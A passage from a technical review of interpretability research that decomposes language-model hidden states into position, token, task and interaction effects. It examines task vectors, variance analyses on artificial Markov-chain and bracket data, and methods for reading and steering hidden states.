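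Nonlinear networks can produce interactions that are absent from the language they are trained on. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word, class and context contributed additively to the scores of the next token. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs at the widest layer, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks can't develop one. The median interaction was only 0.6% of the structure, however, so this experiment does not explain the much larger interactions in the language models.

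A factor's share of the hidden state can also understate its influence on the output. When Houghton and colleagues repeated the analysis on the logits, the share of class in the part-of-speech structure rose from 5–10% to 12–15%, while the interaction's share changed by less than five percentage points.

### From the current token to the next

A hidden state begins as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured how quickly this change happens in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. For every layer, they fitted one linear map from its hidden states to the input embeddings and another to the last layer's hidden states. Each map stretches and rotates the space, and they used the median rotation angle to measure distance.

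In GPT-2 Large, the first of 36 layers increased the hidden states' angle to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced their angle to the output from 71 to 46 degrees, leaving them closer to the output than to the input. The current token may still be easy to recover, because a rotation does not erase information.

Chang and Bergen also searched for small sets of parameters that make bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. A bigram prediction uses only the current token, for example predicting "Francisco" after "San" regardless of the earlier text. About 10 million parameters were enough in every model, and the largest share was in the first feed-forward layer. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reproduced bigram predictions with a correlation of 0.96.

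These subnetworks also reproduced the rotation in the first layer. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the angle to the output fell from 69 to 35 degrees. Removing this subnetwork made the full model repeat a single common token, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. The full model therefore depends on this early conversion of the current token into typical next tokens.

A different method puts the change much later. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states directly with the token embeddings, without fitting a map. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the best matches switched from the current token to the next one around layer 17. In one article, the hidden state at "musical" was closest to "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21 on, although the next word in the article was "chord".

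The two results are compatible. The current token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so it can remain the closest match long after the first layer has added information about likely next tokens. Lys and colleagues also looked for the token that actually came next, which often depends on the wider context. The first layer can supply the usual continuations of a word, but choosing among them takes more layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that early layers were sensitive to changes related to the input and later layers to changes related to the output.

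The shift toward representing the next token can't be the only reason information about the current token fades. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained maps from BERT's hidden states back to its input embeddings and checked whether each output was closer to the correct token's embedding than to any other in the sentence. The success rate fell with depth, even though BERT is trained to fill in missing words, not to predict the next one. The test is also fairly easy, because the only candidates are the few dozen tokens in the same sentence.

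### What a token direction means at each layer

A token direction from an early layer mainly identifies the current token, while one from a late layer mainly reflects what tends to follow it. Two tokens with similar continuations, such as "Mr" and "Dr", should therefore have similar token effects in late layers, however different their embeddings are. A classifier that recognizes the current token from a late hidden state may be relying on the model's predictions. A direction estimated at one layer may also mean something else at another, which matters for edits that use token directions.

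At the last layer, apart from the final rescaling, the logits of the vector μ + ν_a are the average logits over all contexts of token a. Softmax turns an average of logits into a geometric mean of probabilities, so the result differs from the average probabilities. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible and that one of them has a probability of 0.99 in half of the contexts and 0.5 in the other half. Its average probability is 0.745, but the averaged logits give 0.91. The token effect at the last layer therefore resembles a bigram prediction but gives too much weight to contexts in which the model is very confident.

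### Words split into several tokens

A token effect describes a token, which may be only part of a word. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), the Llama 3.1 tokenizer splits "corkscrew" into " c", "orks" and "crew". The token effect of "crew" averages over every word that contains this token, so it carries little information about corkscrews.

A researcher can get a vector for the whole word by treating "corkscrew" as its own level and using the hidden state at its last token, as that study does. This works only after attention has added information from the earlier pieces. At the input, the vector is just the embedding of "crew".

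*From Associations to Activations* instead averages the hidden states of all the pieces. In a model with a causal mask, the hidden state at " c" is the same for "corkscrew" as for any other word that starts with this token after the same text, so including it dilutes the average. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found artifacts when they averaged pieces this way and decided to analyze single tokens. The problem hardly affects Houghton and colleagues' results, because none of their words is split in Pythia and only eight are split in OPT-BabyLM, where they used the last piece.

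### Rare tokens and extreme hidden states

Sampling noise affects rare tokens most. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's BERT data, "retail" occurs 10 times with a variance of 138, so its mean has an expected squared error of 138/10, or about 14. For "hunter", with 770 occurrences and a variance of 180, the error is only 0.2. The true error is often larger, because a rare token's few occurrences may come from the same document.

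These errors also inflate the token's estimated share, by an amount that depends on how tokens are weighted. If tokens are weighted by frequency, the errors add about (number of tokens / number of hidden states) × V_within to V_between, which is 0.2% of V_within for 24,149 tokens and 12.4 million hidden states. If all tokens are weighted equally, the errors add more, because a token with ten occurrences contributes 10% of its own variance and a vocabulary has many such tokens.

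*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) deals with the same problem in numerical answers from language models. It uses partial pooling, which moves uncertain group means toward the common mean. For token effects, this would mean multiplying each estimate by

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance between the true token means and σ² the variance within a token. If τ² is a quarter of σ², the factor is 0.20 for a token that occurs once, 0.71 for ten occurrences and 0.96 for a hundred. Pooling reduces the average error, but it also makes the effects of rare tokens systematically too short.

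Hidden states with extremely large norms, like those at the first token, can distort even the mean of a common token. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B sometimes produces a second such hidden state later in the text, often at a digit. If one in a hundred occurrences of a digit has a hidden state with 100 times the usual norm, that occurrence contributes about as much to the mean as the other 99 combined. Excluding the first position is therefore not enough, and checking the norms of all hidden states before averaging is worthwhile.

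### Words with several senses

If a word has two unrelated senses, its mean hidden state may lie between them and represent neither. The mean for "bank" is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the means for the financial and river senses and p is the proportion of occurrences with the financial sense. For the same model, this mean will be close to m₁ in business news and closer to m₂ in a guide to canals. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite a study of ELMo in which the hidden states of "cell" clustered by meaning.

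Distance from the mean is a poor way to detect such clusters. In 768 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical hidden state is 27.7 from the mean if the word has one sense, and 28.2 if it has two equally common senses whose centers are 10 apart. But the clusters are clearly separate along the line between their centers, because each center is five standard deviations from the mean. A researcher therefore has to look for clusters along particular directions.

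Having multiple senses is not the main reason a token's hidden states vary. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to", which are not usually considered ambiguous, had some of the most variable hidden states, and attributed this to the variety of contexts they occur in. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's BERT data, frequent tokens generally vary more than rare ones. The variance of "once", for example, is three times that of "winked". In Houghton and colleagues' models, knowing whether a word was a noun or a verb explained only another 5 to 11% of the total variance, and most of the variation remained among uses of the same word in the same class.

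## The task effect and its interaction with tokens

The task effect θ_k is the average hidden state in task k minus the average over all tasks. It is usually called a task vector, but most studies have used that name for vectors that contain more than the task effect, or only part of it.

### From injected hidden states to averages

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the term "task vector" from earlier work on model weights and applied it to hidden states. Their prompts listed examples of a task, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They replaced the last input with an unrelated one, such as "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and overwrote the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. Across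 18 simple tasks and seven models, this retained about 80 to 90% of the full prompt's accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without examples or a saved state.

The saved hidden state comes from a single prompt, so it also contains the position mean, the token effect of the arrow and traces of "Plum". These extra parts do little harm when one arrow's hidden state replaces another's, because the replaced state also contained a position mean and the arrow's token effect.

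In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the hidden states at the last token over many prompts for the same task, which removes most traces of individual examples. They added this average to the existing hidden state instead of overwriting it. When prompts contained no examples, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on six tasks only from 5.5% to 9.5%. One likely reason is that they didn't subtract the average over tasks, so they added a second copy of the overall mean along with the task effect.

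Todd and colleagues' function vectors worked much better. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. To choose the heads, they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The ten best of GPT-J's 448 heads produced a vector that raised accuracy to 57.5%. A function vector omits what the other heads and the feed-forward layers contribute, so it is not an estimate of θ_k.

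Later studies judged task vectors mainly by their usefulness. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if inserting it brings accuracy close to that of the full prompt and above that of a prompt without examples. By this standard, the best vector need not be an average. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly for accuracy, and these outperformed vectors taken from hidden states.

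*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) computes a task vector as the difference between a query's hidden states with and without an instruction or examples, averaged over 256 queries. It then splits this vector using the output vectors of the possible answers. In a task that labels film reviews, one part favors both "positive" and "negative" over all other tokens, another favors the correct label over the wrong one, and the rest is a residual. A task vector may therefore already contain a partial prediction, which matters for the interactions in late layers.

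Yan and colleagues define the task vector without reference to its usefulness:

θ_k = lim (E[h_t | task k] − μ_t) as t → ∞.

A long context removes uncertainty about the task, and subtracting μ_t removes everything the tasks have in common. Experiments can then test whether the resulting vector can steer a model.

| Study | Vector | Difference from the task effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | one hidden state at the arrow | adds the mean, the arrow's token effect and traces of the prompt |
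| Todd and colleagues, layer average | average hidden state at the last token | adds the mean and the token effect of the last token |
| Todd and colleagues, function vector | summed average outputs of selected heads | omits other components, keeps what the tasks share in these heads |
| Horiba and colleagues | average change caused by the task context | adds the change that any task context causes |
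| Yan and colleagues | task average minus average over tasks | none, once the context is long enough |

### Three kinds of artificial sequences

Natural text has no list of tasks and no known correct probabilities, so Yan and colleagues work mainly with artificial sequences. Their tasks are loaded dice, Markov chains and, in the regression experiment, sets of weights. A Markov-chain task is a table of 36 probabilities, which gives the probability of each of six tokens following any one of the six.

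The dice and Markov-chain models have six layers with two attention heads each, 128-dimensional hidden states and rotary position encoding. They trained in 10 to 13 minutes on one graphics card. The regression model has 16 layers and took about 50 minutes to train. In the basic version of each experiment, Yan and colleagues trained the model on only three randomly drawn tasks, so it could memorize them. They estimated the effects from 1,024 sequences per task.

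The three experiments differ in what a good prediction requires. In the dice experiment, the last roll doesn't help predict the next one once the model has identified the die. In a Markov chain, the next token depends on both the task and the current token. In the regression experiment, the output depends on the product of the weights and the current input. None of the three requires earlier tokens once the task is known.

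### Stability and additivity by layer

Yan and colleagues test two conditions at long context, stability and additivity. Stability means that the task and current token together determine the hidden state, leaving no within-cell remainder. This is plausible because earlier tokens no longer help with prediction, but a model could still keep information about them.

The next table gives the results at the last position for the dice and Markov-chain models, in percent. Unexplained variance is the share of total variance that lies within cells, and interaction is a share of the variance between cells. Layer 0 is the first layer.

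| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice: unexplained | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Markov: unexplained | 3.7 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Dice: interaction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Markov: interaction | <0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 51.2 |

For the regression model, the corresponding shares come from linear fits with shared and with task-specific slopes.

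| | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: unexplained | 7.5 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Regression: interaction | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 11.7 |

The stability condition holds well in all three experiments, with at most 8.4% of the variance unexplained. But the first two layers of the Markov-chain model meet it almost automatically, because their hidden states mostly reflect the current token, which is one of the two explanatory variables, and contain little information about the task. Their tiny interactions are also weak evidence of additivity, because when tasks barely affect the hidden states, their effects can't vary much from token to token.

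Layer 2 is a more meaningful test of additivity because it has a substantial task effect and an interaction of only 1.9%. Additivity weakens quickly after that layer. Yan and colleagues describe the interaction as small across most layers in all three experiments, but it exceeds 10% in half of the Markov-chain model's layers. At layer 5, the sum of the task and token effects does not account for about half of the differences between cell means.

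The interaction grows large only in the Markov-chain and regression models, which have to combine the task with the current token to make their predictions. The dice model has the same architecture but does not have to combine them, and its interaction never exceeds 1.3%. This suggests that the late interaction comes from the prediction itself rather than from the architecture.

### Do the logits explain the interaction away?

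Yan and colleagues studied the late interaction by fitting their regression on task, current token and output logits to 8,192 Markov-chain sequences. Together, these variables explain 92 to 97% of the variance at every layer. Partial R², the share of the variance left unexplained by the other variables that one group explains, changes with depth as follows.

| | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–3 | Layer 5 |
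|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.03–0.05 | 0.70–0.71 | about 0.42 |
| Current token | 0.89–0.94 | 0.89–0.94 | about 0.73 |
| Logits | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 at layer 2 | 0.86 |

The task is most distinct in layers 2 and 3, so Yan and colleagues recommend extracting task vectors there. They attribute the late departure from additivity to parts of the hidden state that compute the next-token prediction, not to "a genuine task-token interaction". They base this on the finding that the logits absorb nearly all of this departure.

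This conclusion doesn't follow, because the logits depend jointly on task and token. In the two-task example used to calculate the main effects, the interaction was (0.5, 0) for task 1 with token a and for task 2 with token b, and (−0.5, 0) for the other two combinations. Suppose that a logit is +1 in the first two cases and −1 in the others. Adding this logit to the regression explains the interaction completely. But switching from task 2 to task 1 still moves the hidden state by (3, 0) at token a and by only (1, 0) at token b. The regression now attributes the interaction to the logit, but the task vector still doesn't describe the change correctly for either token.

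An accurate Markov-chain model in fact needs an interaction in its last layer. Consider two tasks with the following probabilities that the next token is b rather than c:

| | After token a | After token d |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Task 2 | 20% | 80% |

The difference between the logits of b and c must be 1.39 in the 80% cases and −1.39 in the 20% cases. It averages zero for each task and each token, so the best additive approximation is zero everywhere, which gives 50% in all four cases. Since the logits are a linear function of the rescaled hidden state, adding task and token vectors would produce logit differences that are also sums of task and token terms, apart from the rescaling. The rescaling only multiplies these sums by positive numbers, which can't produce this pattern of signs. Yan and colleagues' transition probabilities are random and usually less extreme, but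 they almost never fit an additive pattern exactly.

The value of 0.86 at layer 5 is also less impressive than it looks. It is a share only of what task and token leave unexplained, although Yan and colleagues at one point describe it as a share of the whole hidden state. With three tasks and six tokens, an interaction can vary across the task-token combinations in (3 − 1)(6 − 1) = 10 independent ways, so if all combinations were equally common, six arbitrary variables that differed between them would on average explain six tenths of an unrelated interaction. A strong relationship is also expected at the last layer because the model computes the logits directly from that layer's hidden state.

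The results support the narrower claim that most of the late interaction is part of the prediction. The dice model is better evidence for this than the regression. It also produces logits in its last layer, but these don't depend on the current token, and the model shows almost no interaction. A further test could use Markov chains in which two tasks have the same next-token probabilities after some tokens but not after others. If the late layers represent only the prediction, their hidden states for the two tasks should be nearly identical after the tokens where the probabilities match.

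For practical purposes, the layer matters more than the cause of the interaction. In the Markov-chain model, a task vector from layer 2 describes nearly the same shift for every token, while one from layer 5 is an average of six rather different shifts.

### Different estimators of the same vectors

Task averages are only one way to estimate task vectors. Yan and colleagues compared them with three alternatives at layer 3 of the Markov-chain model:

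- **Linear discriminant analysis** divides each coordinate of the task averages by its standard deviation within tasks, so noisy coordinates count less.
- **Token-conditioned principal components** are the main directions of variation that remain once the current token is held fixed. A clustering algorithm then finds the tasks without using any labels.
- **Pooled principal components** use the same procedure but ignore the current token.

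The fit in the next table is the R² of a model that predicts each hidden state from the position mean, the token effect and a weighted mixture of the task vectors. The steering error measures the difference between the transformer's predictions and the intended ones after an edit with the task vectors. Without the edit, the error is about 0.23.

| Estimator | Needs task labels | Fit (R²) | Steering error |
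|---|---|---|---|
| Task averages | yes | 0.90 | 0.062 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 0.90 | not given |
| Token-conditioned principal components | no | 0.90 | 0.063 |
| Pooled principal components | no | 0.81 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors of the same length | no | 0.58 | 0.223 |

Random vectors still reach 0.58 because the model also includes the position mean and the token effect, so the useful measure is each estimator's gain above 0.58. By this measure, ignoring the token loses more than a quarter of the gain.

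Principal components are the directions in which the data vary most, whatever the cause. At layer 3, tokens cause about as much variance as tasks, so the leading components mix the two. In the two-task example, the token sum of squares was 16 and the task sum of squares was 4. The first principal component of the four cell means is therefore the token direction, and splitting the data in two along it would separate token a from token b. Subtracting each token's average before computing the components leaves only differences in the task direction.

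The pooled method grouped the Markov-chain sequences correctly by task, so the loss came from the directions it used for the task vectors. It did much worse in a second model, trained on the three main tasks and 64 rarer ones. In that model, its largest mixture weight matched the most probable task at only 51% of positions, compared with 99% for the token-conditioned method and 100% for task averages.

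The agreement among the other three estimators shows that the task vectors do not depend on one particular method, and the token-conditioned method shows that the labels do not create the structure. The agreement provides little evidence about additivity, because task averages exist whether or not tasks and tokens interact. The comparison also leaves out layers 4 and 5, where the interaction is largest and estimators that treat tokens differently would be more likely to disagree.

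### When the current token is not enough

In ordinary text, a prediction usually depends on more than the task and one token. Yan and colleagues extended their Markov chains so that the next token depends on the last w tokens, where w is the order of the chain. They repeated the variance analysis at layer 3, first with the current token as a factor and then with the whole window of w tokens. In the second analysis, each possible window has its own vector, which replaces the token effect. The table shows percentages at the last position.

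| Number of different tokens | Order | Unexplained by task and current token | Unexplained by task and window | Interaction between task and window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 66 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 79 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 77 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 48 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 65 | 17 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 83 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 8 | 0.5 |

The current token leaves about 50% to 90% of the variance unexplained, but the right window reduces this to 18% or less. Stability and additivity therefore also hold for chains with longer memory, except at orders 3 and 5 with the two-token vocabulary, where a 20% interaction remains.

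Some of the best values may be artifacts of small cells. Eight tokens form 32,768 windows of length five. If the analysis used 1,024 sequences per task, as in the main experiments, most windows would occur at most once at a given position. A cell with a single hidden state has no variation within it, so the unexplained share would be close to zero regardless of the model. Order 10 with two tokens would have an average of one sequence per window. The results for orders 5 and 7 with two tokens are more reliable, because they would have about 32 and 8 sequences per window.

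These models were also trained on 64 additional tasks. Even for ordinary first-order chains with eight tokens, task and current token left 16% of the variance at layer 3 unexplained, and their interaction accounted for 25%. In the original model, which had three tasks and six tokens, these figures were 1.2% and 12.5%. The nearly perfect stability in the main experiments may therefore depend partly on how few tasks the models had to learn.

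### Bracket strings

Yan and colleagues also looked for a case in which no window is long enough. They took balanced strings of 20 brackets (a shorter example is "(()())") and scattered each string's brackets, in order, among random tokens. Each of the 16,796 possible strings is a separate task. Predicting a bracket may require information about brackets from much earlier in the sequence.

The share of variance not explained by the task and the last three brackets rose to nearly 100% at brackets where matching required distant information and dropped to almost zero at the others. The stability condition therefore failed at some positions, and the additive model can't hold without it.

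The model had evidently stored the whole history of brackets, rather than just a running count of unmatched opening brackets. The count left 58 to 84% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while the exact sequence of brackets so far left only 2 to 4%. A classifier given just two dimensions of a linear projection could tell all 35 possible seven-bracket beginnings apart with 98.6% accuracy.

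These two sets of measurements are hard to reconcile. The complete string and the number of brackets so far determine the sequence of brackets up to that point. Accounting for that sequence left about 3% of the variance for lengths 7 to 18, so accounting for the task at a given bracket should leave no more than that. The peaks near 100% may come from positions outside this range, or from positions where the sampled strings had barely diverged and there was little variance to explain.

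Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, which they say have no compact summary. Whether they do depends on how the training strings were chosen. If all 16,796 strings are equally likely, the probability that the next bracket opens depends only on how many brackets are unmatched and how many are still to come. Those two counts are then a compact summary, and the model stored far more than it needed. If training used only a small selection of strings, the full history would be useful because it helps to identify the string. In either case, knowing what a good prediction requires is not enough to know which factors will explain the hidden states.

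### Evidence from pretrained models

Yan and colleagues did not test additivity in pretrained language models, which they say would require reliable estimates of task–token interactions for many real tokens. They estimated task vectors for 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as translation and antonyms, in 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 11 of the models, the span of these vectors at the best layer accounted for 51 to 67% of the squared distance between the hidden states of new prompts and their mean. This layer was 41 to 71% of the way through the network. In the remaining model, Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 70%, but it was 38% even for ordinary prose without any task.

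All these hidden states came from the same separator token, just before the answer. The percentages therefore indicate a large task effect at that token, but the effect may differ at others.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at several tokens in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Their prompts marked questions with "Q:" and answers with "A:". Classifiers could use hidden states throughout the text to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained. But when the researchers transferred hidden states to a prompt without examples, only those at the colon in "A:" reliably made the model perform the task.

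This looks like a strong interaction between task and token, but there are other explanations. A hidden state at "Q" can affect the answer only if later positions use the task information in it, so the transfer may fail even if "Q" and the colon contain the same task vector. The classifiers don't distinguish between these explanations either, because Li and colleagues trained a separate one for each token and layer. A direct test would be to train a classifier at one token and apply it at another, or to compare the difference between two task averages at both tokens.

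For some tasks, no single vector may be enough, even at the best token. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector acts like one example, formed as a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. In their simplified linear model, one example with input x₁ and output y₁ provides only the matrix y₁x₁ᵀ, which turns every new input into a multiple of y₁. They constructed one-to-one mappings that no such matrix can represent and confirmed that task vectors failed on them in real language models. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with two counting tasks, where vectors taken from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the full prompts' accuracy. In such cases, the average θ_k is still well defined but doesn't contain everything the model uses to perform the task.

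A task average can also include the effect of prompt format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If all antonym prompts are open-ended and all translation prompts are multiple-choice, the difference between the two task averages will include the effect of format as well as task. Using every format with every task and treating format as another factor would separate the two effects and show how strongly they interact.

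## Reading and editing hidden states with effect directions

A researcher can use effect vectors to read a hidden state, by estimating which effects it contains and how strong they are, or to edit it, by changing those effects and then running the remaining layers. Interactions distort the readings and make the edits inaccurate.

### Reading by joint fit

Reading starts by subtracting the position mean μ_t, which would otherwise overlap with the effect directions and shift every result. The next step is to find the combination of effect directions that comes closest to what is left. If the directions are the columns of a matrix B, least squares gives their coefficients as

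c = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(h − μ_t).

The product Bᵀ(h − μ_t) contains the dot product of h − μ_t with each direction, and (BᵀB)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. Suppose the task direction is (1, 0), the token direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state minus the position mean is (3, 4), which is five times the token direction with no task component. The dot products are 5 for the token and 3 for the task, so the task dot product alone would wrongly suggest a strong task effect. The joint fit gives 5 for the token and 0 for the task. For directions of length 1, the two methods agree only if the directions are perpendicular.

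A joint fit over a whole vocabulary has no unique solution, because there are far more token effects than dimensions. But the researcher usually knows the current token and can subtract its effect before fitting the task effects. If the token is unknown, the fit has to use a short list of candidate tokens or favor combinations with few nonzero coefficients.

Task vectors that sum to zero cause a similar problem, because adding the same amount to all their coefficients doesn't change the weighted sum. Yan and colleagues therefore require the coefficients to add up to one and then adjust them so none is negative, which gives mixture weights. A weight of 1 means the hidden state contains the full vector of one task, and equal weights mean it contains all the task vectors equally.

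At layer 3 of the Markov-chain model, these weights closely tracked the correct probabilities of the three tasks given the sequence so far. A regression on the weights predicted the probabilities in new data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.16 for weights based on random vectors of the same length. The procedure subtracts the position mean but apparently not the token effect, so a token effect that overlaps with the task vectors could be mistaken for evidence about the task. The high R² suggests that this error was small in that model.

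A joint fit does not correct for interactions. In the two-task example, the overall mean is (2, 2), and the cell means for task 1 are (3.5, 4) at token a and (2.5, 0) at token b. Although the task is the same at both tokens, the fitted coefficient of the task 1 vector, (1, 0), is three times as large at token a (1.5) as at token b (0.5).

### Replacing one token with another

The simplest token edit subtracts the effect of the current token a and adds that of another token b:

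h_new = h − ν_a + ν_b.

The original hidden state is μ_t + θ_k + ν_a + γ_ka + ε, so the edited one is μ_t + θ_k + ν_b + γ_ka + ε. The cell mean for task k with token b is μ_t + θ_k + ν_b + γ_kb. On average, the edit therefore misses its target by

γ_kb − γ_ka.

The edit replaces the token effect but keeps the old token's interaction. In the two-task example, ν_a is (0, 2) and ν_b is (0, −2), so changing token a to token b in task 1 gives (3.5, 4) − (0, 2) + (0, −2) = (3.5, 0). The true cell mean is (2.5, 0). The true mean minus the edited state is (−1, 0), which equals the interaction at token b, (−0.5, 0), minus the interaction at token a, (0.5, 0).

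The sums of squares predict how large such errors are. Averaged over all tasks and pairs of tokens, the share of the squared change that the edit misses is

interaction sum of squares / (token sum of squares + interaction sum of squares).

In the example, this is 1/(16 + 1), or about 6%. The same formula applies to Houghton and colleagues' variance shares for words and grammatical classes. At the last layer of their largest Pythia model, replacing one word effect with another while keeping the part of speech would leave out 6.8/(19 + 6.8), or about a quarter, of the squared change between cell means. For subjects and objects, it would leave out about a tenth.

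Even an edit that produces the correct cell mean differs from changing the word in the text. The edit acts at one layer, so later positions can still attend to what earlier layers stored about the original token. It also keeps the within-cell remainder, which may depend on the original token.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested a closely related edit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight states and write the current state after each move. Each state consists of two letters. The first depends only on which moves have occurred, while the second also depends on their order. For each state, they averaged the hidden states at layer 12. They then took two states that differ only in the second letter and added the difference between their averages, restricted to a small subspace, at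 that letter's position. They left the original letter in the text.

The model mostly continued as if the other letter had been there. Its next state followed from the edited letter in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. Changing the upcoming move changed the answer to match, so the edit did more than push the model toward a fixed output. A version based on Mistral-7B reached 93% and 94%.

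This is good evidence that differences between averages can carry information that a large model later uses, at least after training on the task. But it doesn't test additivity, because Shih and colleagues used the difference between the two relevant cell means, which already includes any interaction between the letters. One could test additivity by averaging the difference over three of the four possible first letters and applying the result to states with the fourth.

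### Replacing the task with a mixture

Yan and colleagues edited the task instead of the token. At every position, they replaced the hidden state with

h_new = μ_t + Σ α_k θ_k + (I − P)(h − μ_t).

P projects onto the span of the task vectors, so I − P keeps what is perpendicular to that span. The weights α_k are random and nonnegative, and they add up to one. The edit keeps the position mean, replaces the task component with a mixture set by these weights, and leaves the perpendicular remainder unchanged. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three loaded dice, the model's predicted probabilities should equal 0.7 times the first die's probabilities plus 0.2 times the second's and 0.1 times the third's.

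They measured the distance from this target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. The edit reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression experiment, where the output is a number, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

The three task vectors sum to zero, so they span a plane, and writing any vector from that plane into the hidden state could produce these improvements. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the Markov-chain edit with vectors that spanned the same plane but were wrong for their tasks.

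| Task vectors used in the edit | Divergence from target |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| Rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two swapped | 0.143 |
| Rotated by a random angle (average of 12) | 0.143 |
| All three assigned to the wrong task | 0.198 |
| No edit | 0.233 |

The divergence grows steadily with the rotation, so each vector has to point in the direction of its own task. Even the worst assignment gives a lower divergence than no edit, probably because the unedited model is nearly certain of one task, and almost any mixture is closer on average to a random mixture than a single task is. Random rotations are therefore a fairer baseline than the unedited model, and their average divergence is more than twice that of the correct vectors. Aiming for only the most heavily weighted task gives a divergence of 0.092. The full mixture gives a lower one,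 so the model can act on a blend of tasks, but much of the improvement comes from getting the main task right.

Projection can bring the hidden state closer to its target than subtracting one task vector and adding another. In the two-task example, changing task 1 to task 2 at token a should give (0.5, 4). Subtracting (1, 0) and adding (−1, 0) gives (1.5, 4). The projection edit gives (1, 4), which is half as far from the target, because it removes both the old task effect and the old interaction, (0.5, 0), which lies along the task direction.

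The disadvantage, as with projecting out position, is that the edit also removes any part of the token effect that lies in the task span. A researcher who has estimated the token effects can prevent this by subtracting ν_a before the projection and adding it back afterward. In Yan and colleagues' models, the task span has two of 128 dimensions, so the loss should be small unless token effects are concentrated there. With dozens of tasks, the loss could be much larger.

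Yan and colleagues list causal tests in pretrained models as future work, so their edits show only that task vectors can control small models trained on artificial sequences.

### Token directions from the output side

Researchers can derive a direction for each token from its effect on the output instead of averaging hidden states. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final rescaling and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The direction for a token is its row in the output matrix and is the same at every layer. This works well near the end of the network, but the readings from earlier layers are often meaningless because later layers would still have transformed the hidden state.

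*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for these transformations. For each layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative describes how a small change in the hidden state at position t and layer ℓ would change the final hidden state at the same or a later position t′. J_ℓ is the average of this derivative over all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying the output matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction per token at each layer. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens.

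| Direction for token b | Source | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Token effect | average hidden state at occurrences of b | how having just read b shifts the hidden state |
| Logit lens | row of b in the output matrix | which change would favor b if no layers followed |
| Jacobian lens | that row multiplied by J_ℓ | which small change makes b more likely now or later, on average |

The three directions capture different things and need not be similar. The lens directions describe how the output responds to a change in the hidden state, not how hidden states actually vary.

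To swap two tokens, s and t, the Jacobian lens first reads their coefficients, c_s and c_t, with a joint fit to the lens directions v_s and v_t. It then exchanges the two coefficients and leaves everything outside the span of the two directions unchanged. This is the same as

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

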